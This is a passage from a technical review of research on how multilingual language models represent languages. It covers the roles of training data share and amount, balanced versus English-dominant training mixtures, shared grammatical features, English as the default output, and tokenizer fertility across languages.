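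Two other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares a model's internal state while it solves a mathematics problem in English with its state on the same problem in another language. The states for high-resource languages are closer to those for English than the states for Japanese, Telugu or Swahili are. Some of this closeness could come from reaching the same correct answer, so the study also compares states separately for problems the model solves and problems it fails. Swahili is only weakly similar to English in both groups. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, found that Chinese inputs are closer to English than Korean inputs are. They attribute this to the larger amount of Chinese training text, but they had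 no figures for the amount in either language and did not control for the many other differences between Chinese and Korean.

### Comparing the structure of sentences

Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, looked for differences that averaging a sentence's vectors would hide. In each layer, they measured the distance between every pair of token vectors in a sentence. They then linked all the tokens into a tree, choosing the links with the greatest total similarity. To compare a sentence with its translation, they counted the fewest token insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other, and divided this number by the length of the longer sentence.

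The experiment used 997 sentences in English and seven other languages. German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have a high or medium amount of text. The other three are low-resource languages: Aranese, a variety of Occitan from the Spanish Pyrenees; Guarani, from South America; and Jinghpaw, from Myanmar and neighbouring countries. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the average vectors of all seven languages have a cosine of about 0.9 with the English ones. However, the trees of the four better-resourced languages are fairly close to the English trees, while those of the three low-resource languages are farther away. Script does not explain this difference, because all three low-resource languages use the Latin alphabet and Chinese and Japanese do not.

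But the tokenizer might explain it. Turning a tree with 27 tokens into one with 54 takes at least 27 insertions, so a difference in length alone sets a minimum distance. For sentences of n and m tokens, where m is larger, this minimum is (m − n)/m. The table applies the formula to the average sentence lengths that Sakajo and colleagues report for Gemma.

| Language | Tokens per sentence | Minimum distance from English |
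|---|---|---|
| English | 27.0 | – |
| Chinese | 29.4 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 30.6 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 32.3 | 0.17 |
| German | 35.1 | 0.23 |
| Aranese | 45.9 | 0.41 |
| Guarani | 51.1 | 0.47 |
| Jinghpaw | 54.5 | 0.51 |

The minimum alone separates the same two groups, with the largest jump between German and Aranese. It also puts the three low-resource languages in the order that Sakajo and colleagues observed, with Aranese closest to English and Jinghpaw farthest, which they attribute to Aranese being related to English. The actual distances may well exceed the minimum by an amount that depends on data or relatedness, but showing this would require comparing sentences with equal numbers of tokens. The "low-resource" label also can't be checked against the training data of Gemma and Qwen, because their developers have not released it.

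The study also compares Qwen3 with Qwen3 Swallow 8B, a version trained further on Japanese, which comes closer to an experiment on the amount of data. The further training changed the trees of Japanese sentences but left them about as far from the English trees as before. More text can therefore change how a model represents a language without making that representation more like the English one, at least for a language the model already handled well.

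### What varies along with share

The effect of a language's share of training data is hard to isolate because languages with a lot of training text tend to resemble English in other ways. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, has this problem. In English-dominant models, a language's data share and its grammatical distance from English have a correlation of magnitude 0.89. Only about a fifth of the variation in one is therefore independent of the other, which is too little to determine which of them matters from a handful of languages.

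Comparing many languages does not fully separate the effects of their overlapping characteristics. *DEPART* (2026) fits a statistical model of accuracy across languages, with resource level, fertility, script, language family and several kinds of linguistic distance among the predictors. The linguistic features together explain much of the variation, but the individual effects of fertility and of grammatical, phonological and geographic distance are indistinguishable from zero because these predictors overlap with script and family. Fertility may still have an effect, but differences between existing languages are a poor way to measure it.

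Script and relatedness overlap in a similar way. In *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026), Slavic languages written in Cyrillic cluster separately from those written in the Latin alphabet, but script does not determine the clusters overall. A later section covers experiments on writing systems.

Text quality may also matter. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, word translation improved, most noticeably for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. For that phase, the developers cut English from 50% to 32.5% of the data and raised high-quality sources, such as books and Wikipedia, from 9% to 34.4%. They also added translations between non-English languages, whereas the earlier translated texts had mostly paired other languages with English. Körner and colleagues suspect that these new translations caused the improvement, but better text or the smaller share of English could also have caused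 it. Text quality might also help explain the Maltese result. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, so an unusually large share of its online text consists of careful official translations.

Languages with more training text usually have more translations in the data too, but translations are probably not the main cause of alignment between two languages with plenty of ordinary text. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) tests their effect by training models with different amounts of paired Finnish and English text. All of the models developed shared representations, and after about 200 billion tokens, the general level of alignment did not depend on the amount of paired text. More pairs reduced the number of neurons specific to one language but barely changed the number that both languages use.

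### Foreign text in English corpora

Published shares can also be wrong. Sakajo and colleagues describe Olmo 3 7B as a monolingual English model, yet it translates German into English about as well as Gemma and Qwen. Olmo and Gemma both score 35.4 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, and Qwen scores 36.9. Olmo could hardly score this high without German in its training data.

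Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that supposedly English corpora contain text in other languages, which probably helps explain why models trained on them can work in those languages. They ran a language classifier over six corpora and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. The web corpus C4 contained a good deal of non-English text even though its developers had used a classifier to remove it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the suspected foreign lines from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language, and some contained an English phrase with its translation. In a corpus of stories, though, about a quarter of the lines the classifier had marked as foreign were ordinary English.

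Small percentages of foreign text in the training data were enough to affect what English models could do. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well these models identify parts of speech in other languages. For two sizes of Facebook's RoBERTa, accuracy in a language had rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 with the amount of training text in that language. Grammatical similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for Google's BERT and T5, whose tokenizers replace many non-Latin characters with a placeholder, so these models could not learn much from some of the foreign text they received.

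The same problem affects the Llama 2 comparison. Documents without an identified language make up 8.38% of the total. If 1% of them were in a language that the classifier missed, those documents would make up 0.08% of the corpus, more than the published share of Korean. The values of "at most 0.01%" for Welsh and Kannada are therefore uncertain, and it is risky to draw strong conclusions from the differences between them.

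### Share and amount

Even with perfect records, the Llama 2 comparison could not show whether share or amount matters. The amount of text in a language is its share multiplied by the size of the corpus, so languages in one corpus rank in the same order by either measure. Both measures can vary greatly between corpora. Estonian makes up about 1% of EuroLLM's 4 trillion training tokens, or around 40 billion tokens, which is roughly 200 times as much text as Occitan has in the larger MrBERT corpus.

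If developers add English text and leave another language's text unchanged, that language should become less aligned if alignment depends on its share of the training data, but not if alignment depends on the amount. The distinction matters in practice for languages with little text, such as Guarani, because developers can change the mixture but can't easily find more text.

In an early comparison by Blevins and Zettlemoyer, about 0.78% of RoBERTa's training text was not in English, compared with 0.22% of T5's, but T5's corpus was so much larger that it contained more non-English text overall. RoBERTa was clearly better at identifying parts of speech in other languages. This suggests that share matters more than amount, but the placeholders in T5's tokenizer would explain the result equally well.

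### Models that read only one language

Zhou and colleagues held share constant by using the Goldfish models, a family of small models each trained on a single language. Essentially all of a model's training text is in its own language, so only the amount can vary. Each of nine languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese) has models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The Goldfish developers adjusted these sizes because the same content takes up more bytes in some languages than in others.

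Because the models share no representation space, Zhou and colleagues compared them using CKA, and the scores rose with each increase in training data from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. This held whether the researchers represented each sentence by a plain average of its token vectors or an average weighted towards later tokens, and also when they compared individual words. Scores for shuffled sentences stayed low, so the gap between true and shuffled pairs also grew.

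The increase in CKA between 10 and 100 megabytes could be due to model size alone, because the models also grow from 39 million to 125 million parameters at that step. CKA also rises from 5 to 10 megabytes and from 100 to 1,000 megabytes, where model size stays the same, so these two increases are better evidence that the amount of data matters.

With 1,000 megabytes of training data, every pair of languages is well above its baseline. On FLORES sentences, last-layer CKA for the 36 pairs is between 0.76 and 0.86, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 after shuffling. The averages in the paper's summary, 0.78 and 0.17, don't quite match these figures, but the gap is larger than 0.5 in both cases. The gap also appears outside the Goldfish models. Five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which separate groups developed for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, had an average CKA of 0.71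 for true translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

English text in the other corpora could undermine the result, so Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each training corpus. At most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora were in English. That is about 1 megabyte in 1,000, less than the smallest amount any of the models trained on.

### Low-resource languages with equal data

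If languages such as Swahili align poorly because models are trained on little text in them, the gap between them and French should shrink when the amount of training text is equal. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing the English model with models of four languages usually considered low-resource, each trained on 1,000 megabytes of text. The table shows CKA in the middle layer.

| Language paired with English | Script | True translations | Shuffled sentences |
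|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | Latin | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Northern Uzbek | Latin | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.81 | 0.41 |

For comparison, English and French have a last-layer value of 0.86 (0.24 when shuffled), and English and Chinese have 0.82 (0.23). By this measure, Swahili is about as similar to English as Chinese is. In Llama 2, by contrast, Li and colleagues' similarity score for Amharic was 0.202. The two measures are on different scales, but nothing in the Goldfish results suggests that these languages are inherently hard to align.

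Amharic is a partial exception. Its score for true translations falls in the range of the high-resource pairs, but its baseline is much higher, so the difference is only about 0.4, compared with at least 0.51 for each of the 36 high-resource pairs. Much of Amharic's similarity to English evidently does not come from matching meanings.

Some of the similarity found for Swahili could come from English text in its corpus. About 1.5% of the lines were in English, or roughly 15 megabytes, which is more than the two smallest groups of models were trained on. This is less of a concern for Uzbek, which had about 0.2% English and a difference of 0.55.

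### Relatedness when the amount is equal

Even with equal training data, some pairs of languages align better than others. Among the nine main languages, English and French have the highest CKA, and Arabic and Hindi have one of the lowest. Zhou and colleagues correlated the CKA values of all 36 pairs with several kinds of linguistic distance. Syntactic distance, which compares features such as word order, was the strongest predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.64, meaning that languages with more different grammars tend to have less similar models.

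CKA was also lower for pairs of models that had learned their languages less well, as measured by how accurately they predicted the test sentences (rank correlation −0.43). Prediction accuracy alone explains about 19% of the variation in CKA between pairs, and adding syntactic distance brings this to about 38%. This supports the suspicion that Chinese scores below Spanish in Llama 2 partly because it is less like English, regardless of the two languages' shares of the training data.

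The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Nine languages produce 36 pairs, but each language appears in eight of them, so the pairs are not independent. Grammatical distance also correlates with distance in ancestry and geography, and the study does not try to separate them. Chinese and Japanese are an exception, since they differ greatly in grammar, yet each has its highest CKA with the other (0.83). The two models have no vocabulary in common, so shared tokens can't explain this similarity.

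### From similar layouts to a shared space

The rotations that Zhou and colleagues fitted between pairs of models are stronger evidence than CKA. They matched most sentences to their translations in the last layer, and even more in the middle layers. In the best layer, they matched English sentences to the correct translation 98% of the time for French and Chinese and 92% of the time for Arabic, even when the wrong options included the roughly 4,000 sentences used to fit the rotations. More flexible mappings, which could also stretch the space, matched fewer sentences correctly in the last layer.

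The patching test showed that one model can use another's vectors after rotation. Without rotation, English vectors did worse than random ones. The same rotations also worked for facts other than capitals, such as which country a city is in, though less reliably for some of them.

These two tests cover only the high-resource languages at 1,000 megabytes. CKA provides the only evidence that alignment grows with data and that Swahili and Amharic can match better-resourced languages.

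Researchers may be able to align two languages that a model has not aligned itself. Zhou and colleagues had to supply the rotation. A multilingual model has to learn matching directions during training, or its later layers can't treat a Swahili vector like an English one. A language's share of the data could affect this learning even if the amount of data determines the language's layout. At three to five bytes per token, Occitan's 191 million tokens in the MrBERT corpus come to between 0.6 and 1 gigabyte, close to the amount used to train the largest Goldfish models. A Goldfish model devotes all its parameters to that text, whereas a multilingual model must use the same parameters for trillions of tokens in other languages. Experiments that train languages together and vary the share of English could test whether the other languages worsen or improve the model's representation of Occitan.

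## English-dominant against balanced training data

English text in a training mixture could either help or harm a model's learning of the other languages. A model that has learned English thoroughly might reuse much of that knowledge for Occitan, and so need less Occitan text. Or English might take up so much of the model's capacity that it represents Occitan poorly. Comparing commercial models can't show which happens, because they differ in much more than their language mix, so several teams have trained small models from scratch and changed mainly the mix.

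### Two copies of English

Real languages differ in grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, and any of these differences could limit what a model transfers from one language to another. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, removed these differences by training models on copies of English, which they call cloned languages. They built a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens from English books and then duplicated it, so that "house" might be token 500 in one copy and token 16,500 in the other. For each passage of training text, they picked a copy at random, with a fixed probability, and encoded the whole passage with it. The two cloned languages have identical grammar and meanings but share no tokens. The vectors for tokens 500 and 16,500 start out unrelated, and the model has to learn that they are equivalent.

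To see whether it does, the team measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity also falls simply because a model has more text in a language. To correct for this, Schäfer and colleagues calculated token efficiency:

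token efficiency = (tokens a one-language model needs to reach the same perplexity) / (tokens of that language in the mixture)

The numerator is an estimate from a curve fitted to monolingual models trained on varying amounts of text. A ratio above 1 means the rest of the mixture helped the language, while a ratio below 1 means training on that language alone would have worked better.

The main experiments used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, and 1.2 billion training tokens in total. In the table, the number before each slash is for the first copy and the number after it is for another copy.

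| Mixture | Tokens in each other copy | Perplexity | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, 50/50 | 0.6 billion | 26.1 / 26.1 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90/10 | 0.12 billion | 22.5 / 32.8 | 1.00 / 2.08 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | 0.12 billion | 35.5 / 35.7 | 1.69 / 1.67 |
| Ten copies, one with 50% | 0.067 billion | 24.6 / 33.4 | 1.15 / 3.56 |

With an even split, the model did not benefit from the equivalence. It reached a perplexity of 26.1, slightly worse than the 25.3 of a model trained on just one copy's 0.6 billion tokens, so adding the other copy slightly hurt performance. With a 90/10 split, the model reached a perplexity of 32.8 on the rare copy, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same amount of that text alone. The rare copy's 0.12 billion tokens were as effective as about 0.25 billion tokens on their own.

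The rare copy's perplexity is still worse with 10% of the data than with 50%, because it has a fifth of the text. Token efficiency measures how much the model learns per token, so it can be higher even when the final model is worse. With ten copies, however, the nine rare ones did better alongside a dominant copy than in an even split, despite having less text. When one copy made up half the data, each of the others had 67 million tokens instead of 120 million, but their perplexity fell from about 35.6 to 33.4.

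Efficiency is also well above 1 with ten equal copies, but not with two. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to learn ten languages separately, so it has to share representations between them. A dominant language can therefore lead to sharing, and limited capacity may too.

### How a dominant copy changes the representations

The gains in the cloned languages came with closer alignment. In the even split, the vectors for matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, hardly more than random pairs. In a strongly unbalanced mixture it was 0.28, though the paper gives the split as 90/10 in one place and 95/5 in another. Frequent tokens aligned better than rare ones.

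A more telling measure is the similarity between gradients. A gradient is the list of small changes that training would make to the model's parameters after one passage. If the gradients for the same passage in the two copies point in similar directions, what the model learns from one copy also improves its predictions on the other. Their cosine similarity was 0.07 with an even split and 0.53 with a 90/10 split. Models trained on less balanced mixtures also transferred skills better. After further training on language-understanding tasks in the main copy alone, they were more accurate on the same tasks in the rare copy.

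Cosine similarity between internal vectors is a poor guide on its own to whether a model uses a shared space. In layer 4, matching tokens scored 0.88 in the evenly split model and 0.96 in the 90/10 model. Judged by that layer, both models have a shared space, but only one of them used it. The gap was much wider near the output, with scores of 0.46 and 0.90 in layer 10. These scores have no baseline from unrelated tokens, so anisotropy may account for part of the 0.88.

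The advantage of imbalance grew with scale. With twice as much training text, the rare copy's efficiency at 90/10 rose above 3, while efficiency in the even split fell to 0.73. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model was better than the evenly split model on both copies, even though its rare copy had a fifth as much text as either copy in the even split. The same was true of a larger model with about 300 million parameters.

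Schäfer and colleagues then asked whether a model could benefit from imbalance without permanently neglecting one language. They gave the first copy 90% of the text during the first half of training and 10% during the second. With 3.6 billion tokens, this schedule produced perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 for both copies under a constant even split. Each copy made up half the text overall in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the imbalance at each point in training. Training on one copy alone and then only on the other worked very badly, because the model forgot the first.

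### English and French

The team then replaced the second copy with French. They trained the same kind of model on English and French books, once with entirely separate vocabularies and once with the two languages' shared tokens merged. Most of the effect on alignment disappeared.

| Vocabulary | English/French split | Token efficiency, English | Token efficiency, French | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
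| Separate | 50/50 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Separate | 90/10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Merged | 50/50 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Merged | 90/10 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.14 |

The rare language still benefits from the dominant one, whether or not the dominant one is English. With merged vocabularies, 0.12 billion tokens of French are as effective as about 0.15 billion, and when English is the rare language its efficiency is 1.33. But the similarity of gradients, and of internal vectors in most layers, barely changes between the splits. The gain must come from something these measures do not capture, or from knowledge that transfers without closer alignment, such as how to treat names and punctuation.

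Scale also worked differently. With longer training, the efficiency of French at 90/10 fell below 1, towards its value in the even split, but a larger model nearly doubled it. The alternating schedule that worked well for clones made English clearly worse and didn't improve French. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that models this small rely mostly on surface patterns, which clones share but English and French don't. In a model that represents more meaning, English and French might behave more like the clones. Their largest runs, with 336 million parameters and 4.8 billion tokens, are too small to test this.

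A more recent experiment with three real languages also found little advantage in either direction. In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models of about 110 million parameters for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in learning language from limited text. Each model was trained on 100 million tokens from the English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedias, adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs. In one mixture, the three languages had equal shares. In the others, one language had 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and the other two split the rest.

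The balanced model averaged 46.23 on tests in all three languages. The best model, trained on 60% Dutch, scored 46.67. The best English-dominant mixture (80%) scored 46.51 and the best Chinese-dominant one (60%) scored 46.33. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a balanced mixture is not necessarily the best, but they had only one run per mixture and advise against generalising. Their caution is justified, because although nine of the 15 unbalanced models beat the balanced one, chance would produce a similar number if the mixture made no difference, and the best of 15 runs will usually beat a single run. Each mixture also had its own tokenizer, so the data was not the only thing that changed. The study measured only performance, not alignment.

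Its result on the order of training is much clearer. Fifteen models trained on the dominant language alone, then on a balanced mixture of all three languages. All of them did worse than models trained on the same text in random order. With 80% English, the average fell by 3.29 points, and Dutch and Chinese fell most, although the amount of text in each was the same. In the clone experiments too, earlier training on the first copy alone did not help the second (efficiency 0.47), although the lower learning rate late in training may have contributed. A dominant language seems to help others only if the model learns them at the same time.

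### From 90% English to none

These experiments leave open whether a shared space needs a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues designed their five-language models to test this. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. Another model had no English and 25% of each of the other four languages. All the models used the same vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, which the team built from equal numbers of tokens in the five languages. An ordinary tokenizer gives more of its vocabulary to English as the English share of the training data rises, so its effects could be mistaken for effects of the mixture.

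In the 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most evenly shared features whether English made up 90% of the training text or 20%. In the model trained without English, evenness peaked in layers 5 and 6. Web text in French or Arabic usually contains some stray English, but hardly enough to make English dominant. Sharing in the middle layers therefore doesn't depend on English or any other dominant language.

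The models also predicted the minority languages well after training on very little text in them. At 90% English, each minority language had 2.5% of about 3.55 billion tokens, or some 89 million, an eighth of what it had in the balanced mixture. According to Harrasse and colleagues, more English worsened the models' predictions in other languages only slightly, if at all. This resembles the high token efficiency of rare clones. The study included no single-language models for comparison, though, so the size of any benefit from English is unknown.

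A large share of English did more damage on particular tasks. The team traced how the models complete a sentence asking for the opposite of "men". When a model answered correctly, it used a group of features for the pair "men and women". At 90% English, this group was missing for Arabic, and the model tended to repeat "men". At 50% English, the group appeared for Arabic. Adding the missing features by hand restored the right answer, so their absence was a cause of the failure. This is good evidence that English dominance can keep a model from using a concept it represents when it processes a minority language. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers assembled the feature groups manually and tried many strengths for each intervention.

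Even with equal data for each language, the balanced model activated these features more strongly in English than in the other languages. This is partly because the tokenizer still split many Arabic words into small pieces, as the next section explains.

### Does English pull the other languages towards it?

Harrasse and colleagues also report that the training mixture affects which languages share features. They measured what share of each language's frequently active features were also frequently active in English. This overlap rose from about 77% in the model trained on 20% English to about 84% in the one trained on 90%. Overlap among the other four languages averaged 89% in the 20% model and moved closer to the overlap with English as the share of English grew. They interpret this as convergence on English.

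The percentages are difficult to interpret because they don't fit the paper's definition, which assigns a feature to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to both French and English only if its activity were split exactly in half between them, so overlap should be close to zero. The count must have used a looser criterion. The pattern across languages is also odd. In the model trained on 90% English, Chinese and Arabic share 86.6% of their features, but French and German share only 78.1%. The rise from 77% to 84% may be real, but it is weak evidence that English reorganises the shared space.

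The paper's broader claim is that sharing is "an architectural property". The models trained without a dominant language do show that sharing doesn't require one. But all the models trained from scratch have the same basic architecture, so the experiment can't show that this architecture causes the sharing. The four-layer models, which were trained on simpler text, also have this architecture but lack the rise in the middle layers.

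The claim also rests on only five languages, each with plenty of text, and on models with at most 178 million parameters. An existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, shows a similar pattern, but it adds no evidence about balance because the team did not control its training data. The safest conclusion is that 12-layer models of this kind develop features common to several languages under very different mixtures of training data. The results do not show whether a language with 0.003% of the data would share those features.

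### Shared grammar in a mostly English model

Larger models give some idea of whether balance matters beyond this scale. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, with Aya-23 8B, which Cohere developed for 23 languages. The paper looked for representations of grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in those 23 languages.

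For each language and category, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the category from the vectors in layer 16, halfway through the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated which 32 of its features influenced each classifier most. For some categories, the overlap between languages, measured as intersection over union, was as high as 50%, which means two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

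The classifiers also depended mostly on the shared features. When the researchers removed every feature shared by at least two languages, the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama 3 dropped to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. In a separate test, the researchers had Llama 3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they forced a single shared feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed, for example, a present-tense sentence into the past tense, usually without affecting gender or number. For some categories, changing one feature was not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense.

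The amount of overlap was similar in the two models, with a few exceptions. Brinkmann and colleagues had suggested that a mostly English model might learn more robust abstractions, because it learns one language well before extending what it learned to others, while a balanced model might learn separate rules for each language and never merge them. The similar overlap doesn't support that idea, but it suggests that training mostly on English doesn't prevent a model from learning shared grammar, at least for languages with a reasonable amount of text.

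The comparison is limited because Llama 3 and Aya-23 differ in more than their data mix, and the study covers only one layer. The autoencoders also learned their features from mostly English text, so they may have missed features specific to other languages and made sharing look more common than it is. The researchers did check that the autoencoders reconstruct vectors from other languages well, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

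### A model built for balance

Tiny Aya, a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models covering about 70 languages, is a more deliberate attempt at balance, though not at giving every language the same share. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes weighting the tokenizer's training text by both the available data and groups of languages with the same family and script. Each language's share is its data weight times its group weight, divided by the sum of these products over all languages. Suppose there are only two languages, one with a data weight of 0.9 and a group weight of 0.2, and the other with 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the second language's share rises from 10% to about 31%.

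Tiny Aya's developers used the same groups to balance low-resource languages in the main training text, which totals 6 trillion tokens, but they don't publish each language's share. English remains the largest language in the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. Tiny Aya therefore gives smaller languages more weight than usual but still has a leading language.

Cohere Labs' blog post *Inside Tiny Aya* examines what such a model shares across 61 languages by breaking the vectors in layer 28 of 36 down into 16,384 features. About 76% of the features respond to languages in many different scripts, 6% mainly to one script and only 1.4% mainly to one language. The remaining 16% fit none of these categories. The 1.4% figure is very low for a layer so close to the output, where other studies find more language-specific features.

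The figures depend heavily on the counting method. An average token of Irish activates about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati, so a first count assigned 752 of the 941 language-specific features to Irish. Correcting for how active each language is left 226 such features, just over half of them still Irish or Welsh. More features are also active per token than during the autoencoder's training (about 140 instead of 64), and weakly active ones tend to look universal. Above all, there is no English-dominant model of the same design for comparison. Extensive sharing is compatible with Tiny Aya's balanced design, but it also occurs in Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are less balanced.

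### What a second language does to English

If languages share representations, adding a language should change how a model represents English, just as English might influence how it represents other languages. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 models of 310 million parameters each, all with the same architecture and tokenizer. Some trained only on English. The others alternated between equal blocks of English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

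To compare an English-only model with a bilingual one, the researchers used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's vectors onto the other's. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fall along 50 contrasts, such as the line from "red" to "white". "Wedding dress", for example, might lie nearer to white in one model and nearer to red in the other. These positions also differ somewhat between two English-only models that start from different random numbers, so the researchers subtracted that difference from every result.

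The bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons, which covered eight languages under four training conditions. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where languages share the most representations. They were almost absent from the token vectors at the input. In one set of comparisons, the average excess over the baseline was 0.014 at the input and 0.386 in the later layers. Longer vectors in some layers could inflate such differences, but the peak in the middle layers remained after the team corrected for length.

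Adding a second language to an English model's training data increases the total amount of training or, if the total is held fixed, reduces the amount of English. Mukherjee and colleagues tried both arrangements and found median differences of 0.16 to 0.18 with equal English and 0.32 to 0.53 with equal totals. Neither extra training nor missing English can explain both results, but each could contribute to one of them. Some concepts also moved towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model learned alongside English, which is more direct evidence that the particular language matters. This evidence is less certain, however, because there was only one run per bilingual condition and the published examples illustrate such reversals rather than measure how common they are.

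Half of the training for these models was in the second language. A language with 0.1% of the data would presumably shift English much less, while English would strongly influence it. The study does not test whether the shifts change what the models write, but its results do count against the idea that a model first forms an English space and then fits other languages into it without changing it. The shifts were already present at the first saved checkpoint, after 500 of 3,000 training steps.

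### English as the default output

English has a privileged position in models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the shared features for "large" promote the English word most directly. This is compatible with concepts not depending on English, because representing a concept and choosing a word for it are different steps.

Each feature raises or lowers the scores of the words the model might produce. Training strengthens the effects that most often lead to the right next token. If nine tenths of the text is English, the right word for the concept "large" is usually *large*, so a strong direct link from the shared feature to that word helps most of the time. For French text, the model needs an additional signal that favours French words.

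Suppose the shared feature adds 2 points to the score of *large* and 1 point to the score of the French *grand*. If these are the only candidates, the model gives *large* a probability of about 73% and *grand* about 27%. If a feature for French context then adds 3 points to *grand*, the scores become 2 and 4, and the probability of *grand* rises to about 88%. The concept is the same in both cases, and the English word is more likely only when the signal for another language is weak or absent. These numbers are invented, but the arrangement matches what researchers have found in Haiku.

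Harrasse and colleagues found signs of the same arrangement in their own models and in Llama 3.2 1B. Each language has a few late-layer features that are active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. Dominant languages have fewer of these features, as expected if a dominant language requires less of an explicit signal. In some traces from the model with 90% English, the model answered in English without the late group of English features. When the team switched off one language's late features and inserted another's, the word in the new language rose sharply in the ranking. Moving it to first place usually took further adjustments, so these features are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

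Qian and Scherrer's measurements in Gemma 3 4B also fit, since the model settles on a specific non-English language several layers later than it settles on English. Harrasse and colleagues also saw the largest changes in late layers when they trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German.

English does not dominate for every kind of word. *do language models think in english*, a blog post that summarises research on this question, reports that prepositions and determiners seldom pass through an English form in Llama 3.1 70B or Aya-23 35B, a larger version of the multilingual model above. These words have no meaning that carries over neatly between languages. Harrasse and colleagues likewise found that their models predict such words mostly with language-specific features. The blog post reports that facts, by contrast, seem to have a common representation across languages, though the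 models' output in those experiments was most often in English.

A wrong or English answer to a Swahili question can therefore have different causes. The model may never have connected the Swahili words to the shared concept, as with "men" in Arabic, or it may have mapped them to it but lacked a strong enough signal to express the concept in Swahili. More Swahili text could help with both, but aligning Swahili more closely with English in the middle layers would do little for the second.

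## Tokenizer fertility and the work of the early layers

A model may fail to connect a Swahili word to a shared concept because the tokenizer has cut the word into pieces. The usual measure of this cutting is fertility:

fertility = tokens in a text / words in the text

English has a fertility of 1.2 to 1.3 on recent tokenizers, so most English words are a single token. At a fertility of 4, a word is split into four tokens on average.

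Fertility is easy to confuse with vocabulary allocation (how much of the vocabulary serves a language) and vocabulary overlap (the tokens two languages share). The two copies of English that Schäfer and colleagues used, for example, have the same fertility and the same number of vocabulary entries but no overlap.

In the five-language tokenizer that Harrasse and colleagues trained on equal amounts of each language, Arabic has a higher fertility than English (1.97 tokens per word, compared with 1.53), though it probably isn't short of vocabulary. To check for a shortage, they calculated a ratio for each language: 1.06 for Arabic, 1.03 for Chinese, 1.00 for German, 0.99 for English and 0.96 for French. They describe these ratios as tokens per word, but that measure can't fall below 1, as the English and French ratios do, so the ratios probably compare the shared tokenizer with one built for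 each language alone. If so, a tokenizer of its own would reduce Arabic's token count by only about 6%.

### Fertility on recent tokenizers

The table combines two sets of measurements. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted tokens in professional translations of the same sentences. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) used two megabytes of web text per language.

| Language | Tokenizer | Fertility | Unit | Source |
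|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5 | 1.22 | word | Somide |
| Hausa | GPT-5 | 1.64 | word | Somide |
| Swahili | GPT-5 | 1.87 | word | Somide |
| Zulu | GPT-5 | 2.75 | word | Somide |
| Amharic | GPT-5 | 8.97 | word | Somide |
| Amharic | Llama 4 | 3.74 | word | Somide |
| Amharic | Gemma 4 | 3.04 | word | Somide |
| N'Ko (West Africa) | GPT-5 | 10.87 | word | Somide |
| English | gpt-oss | 1.3 | word | Gubler |
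| French | gpt-oss | 1.5 | word | Gubler |
| German | gpt-oss | 1.7 | word | Gubler |
| Chinese | Kimi K2 | 0.67 | character | Gubler |
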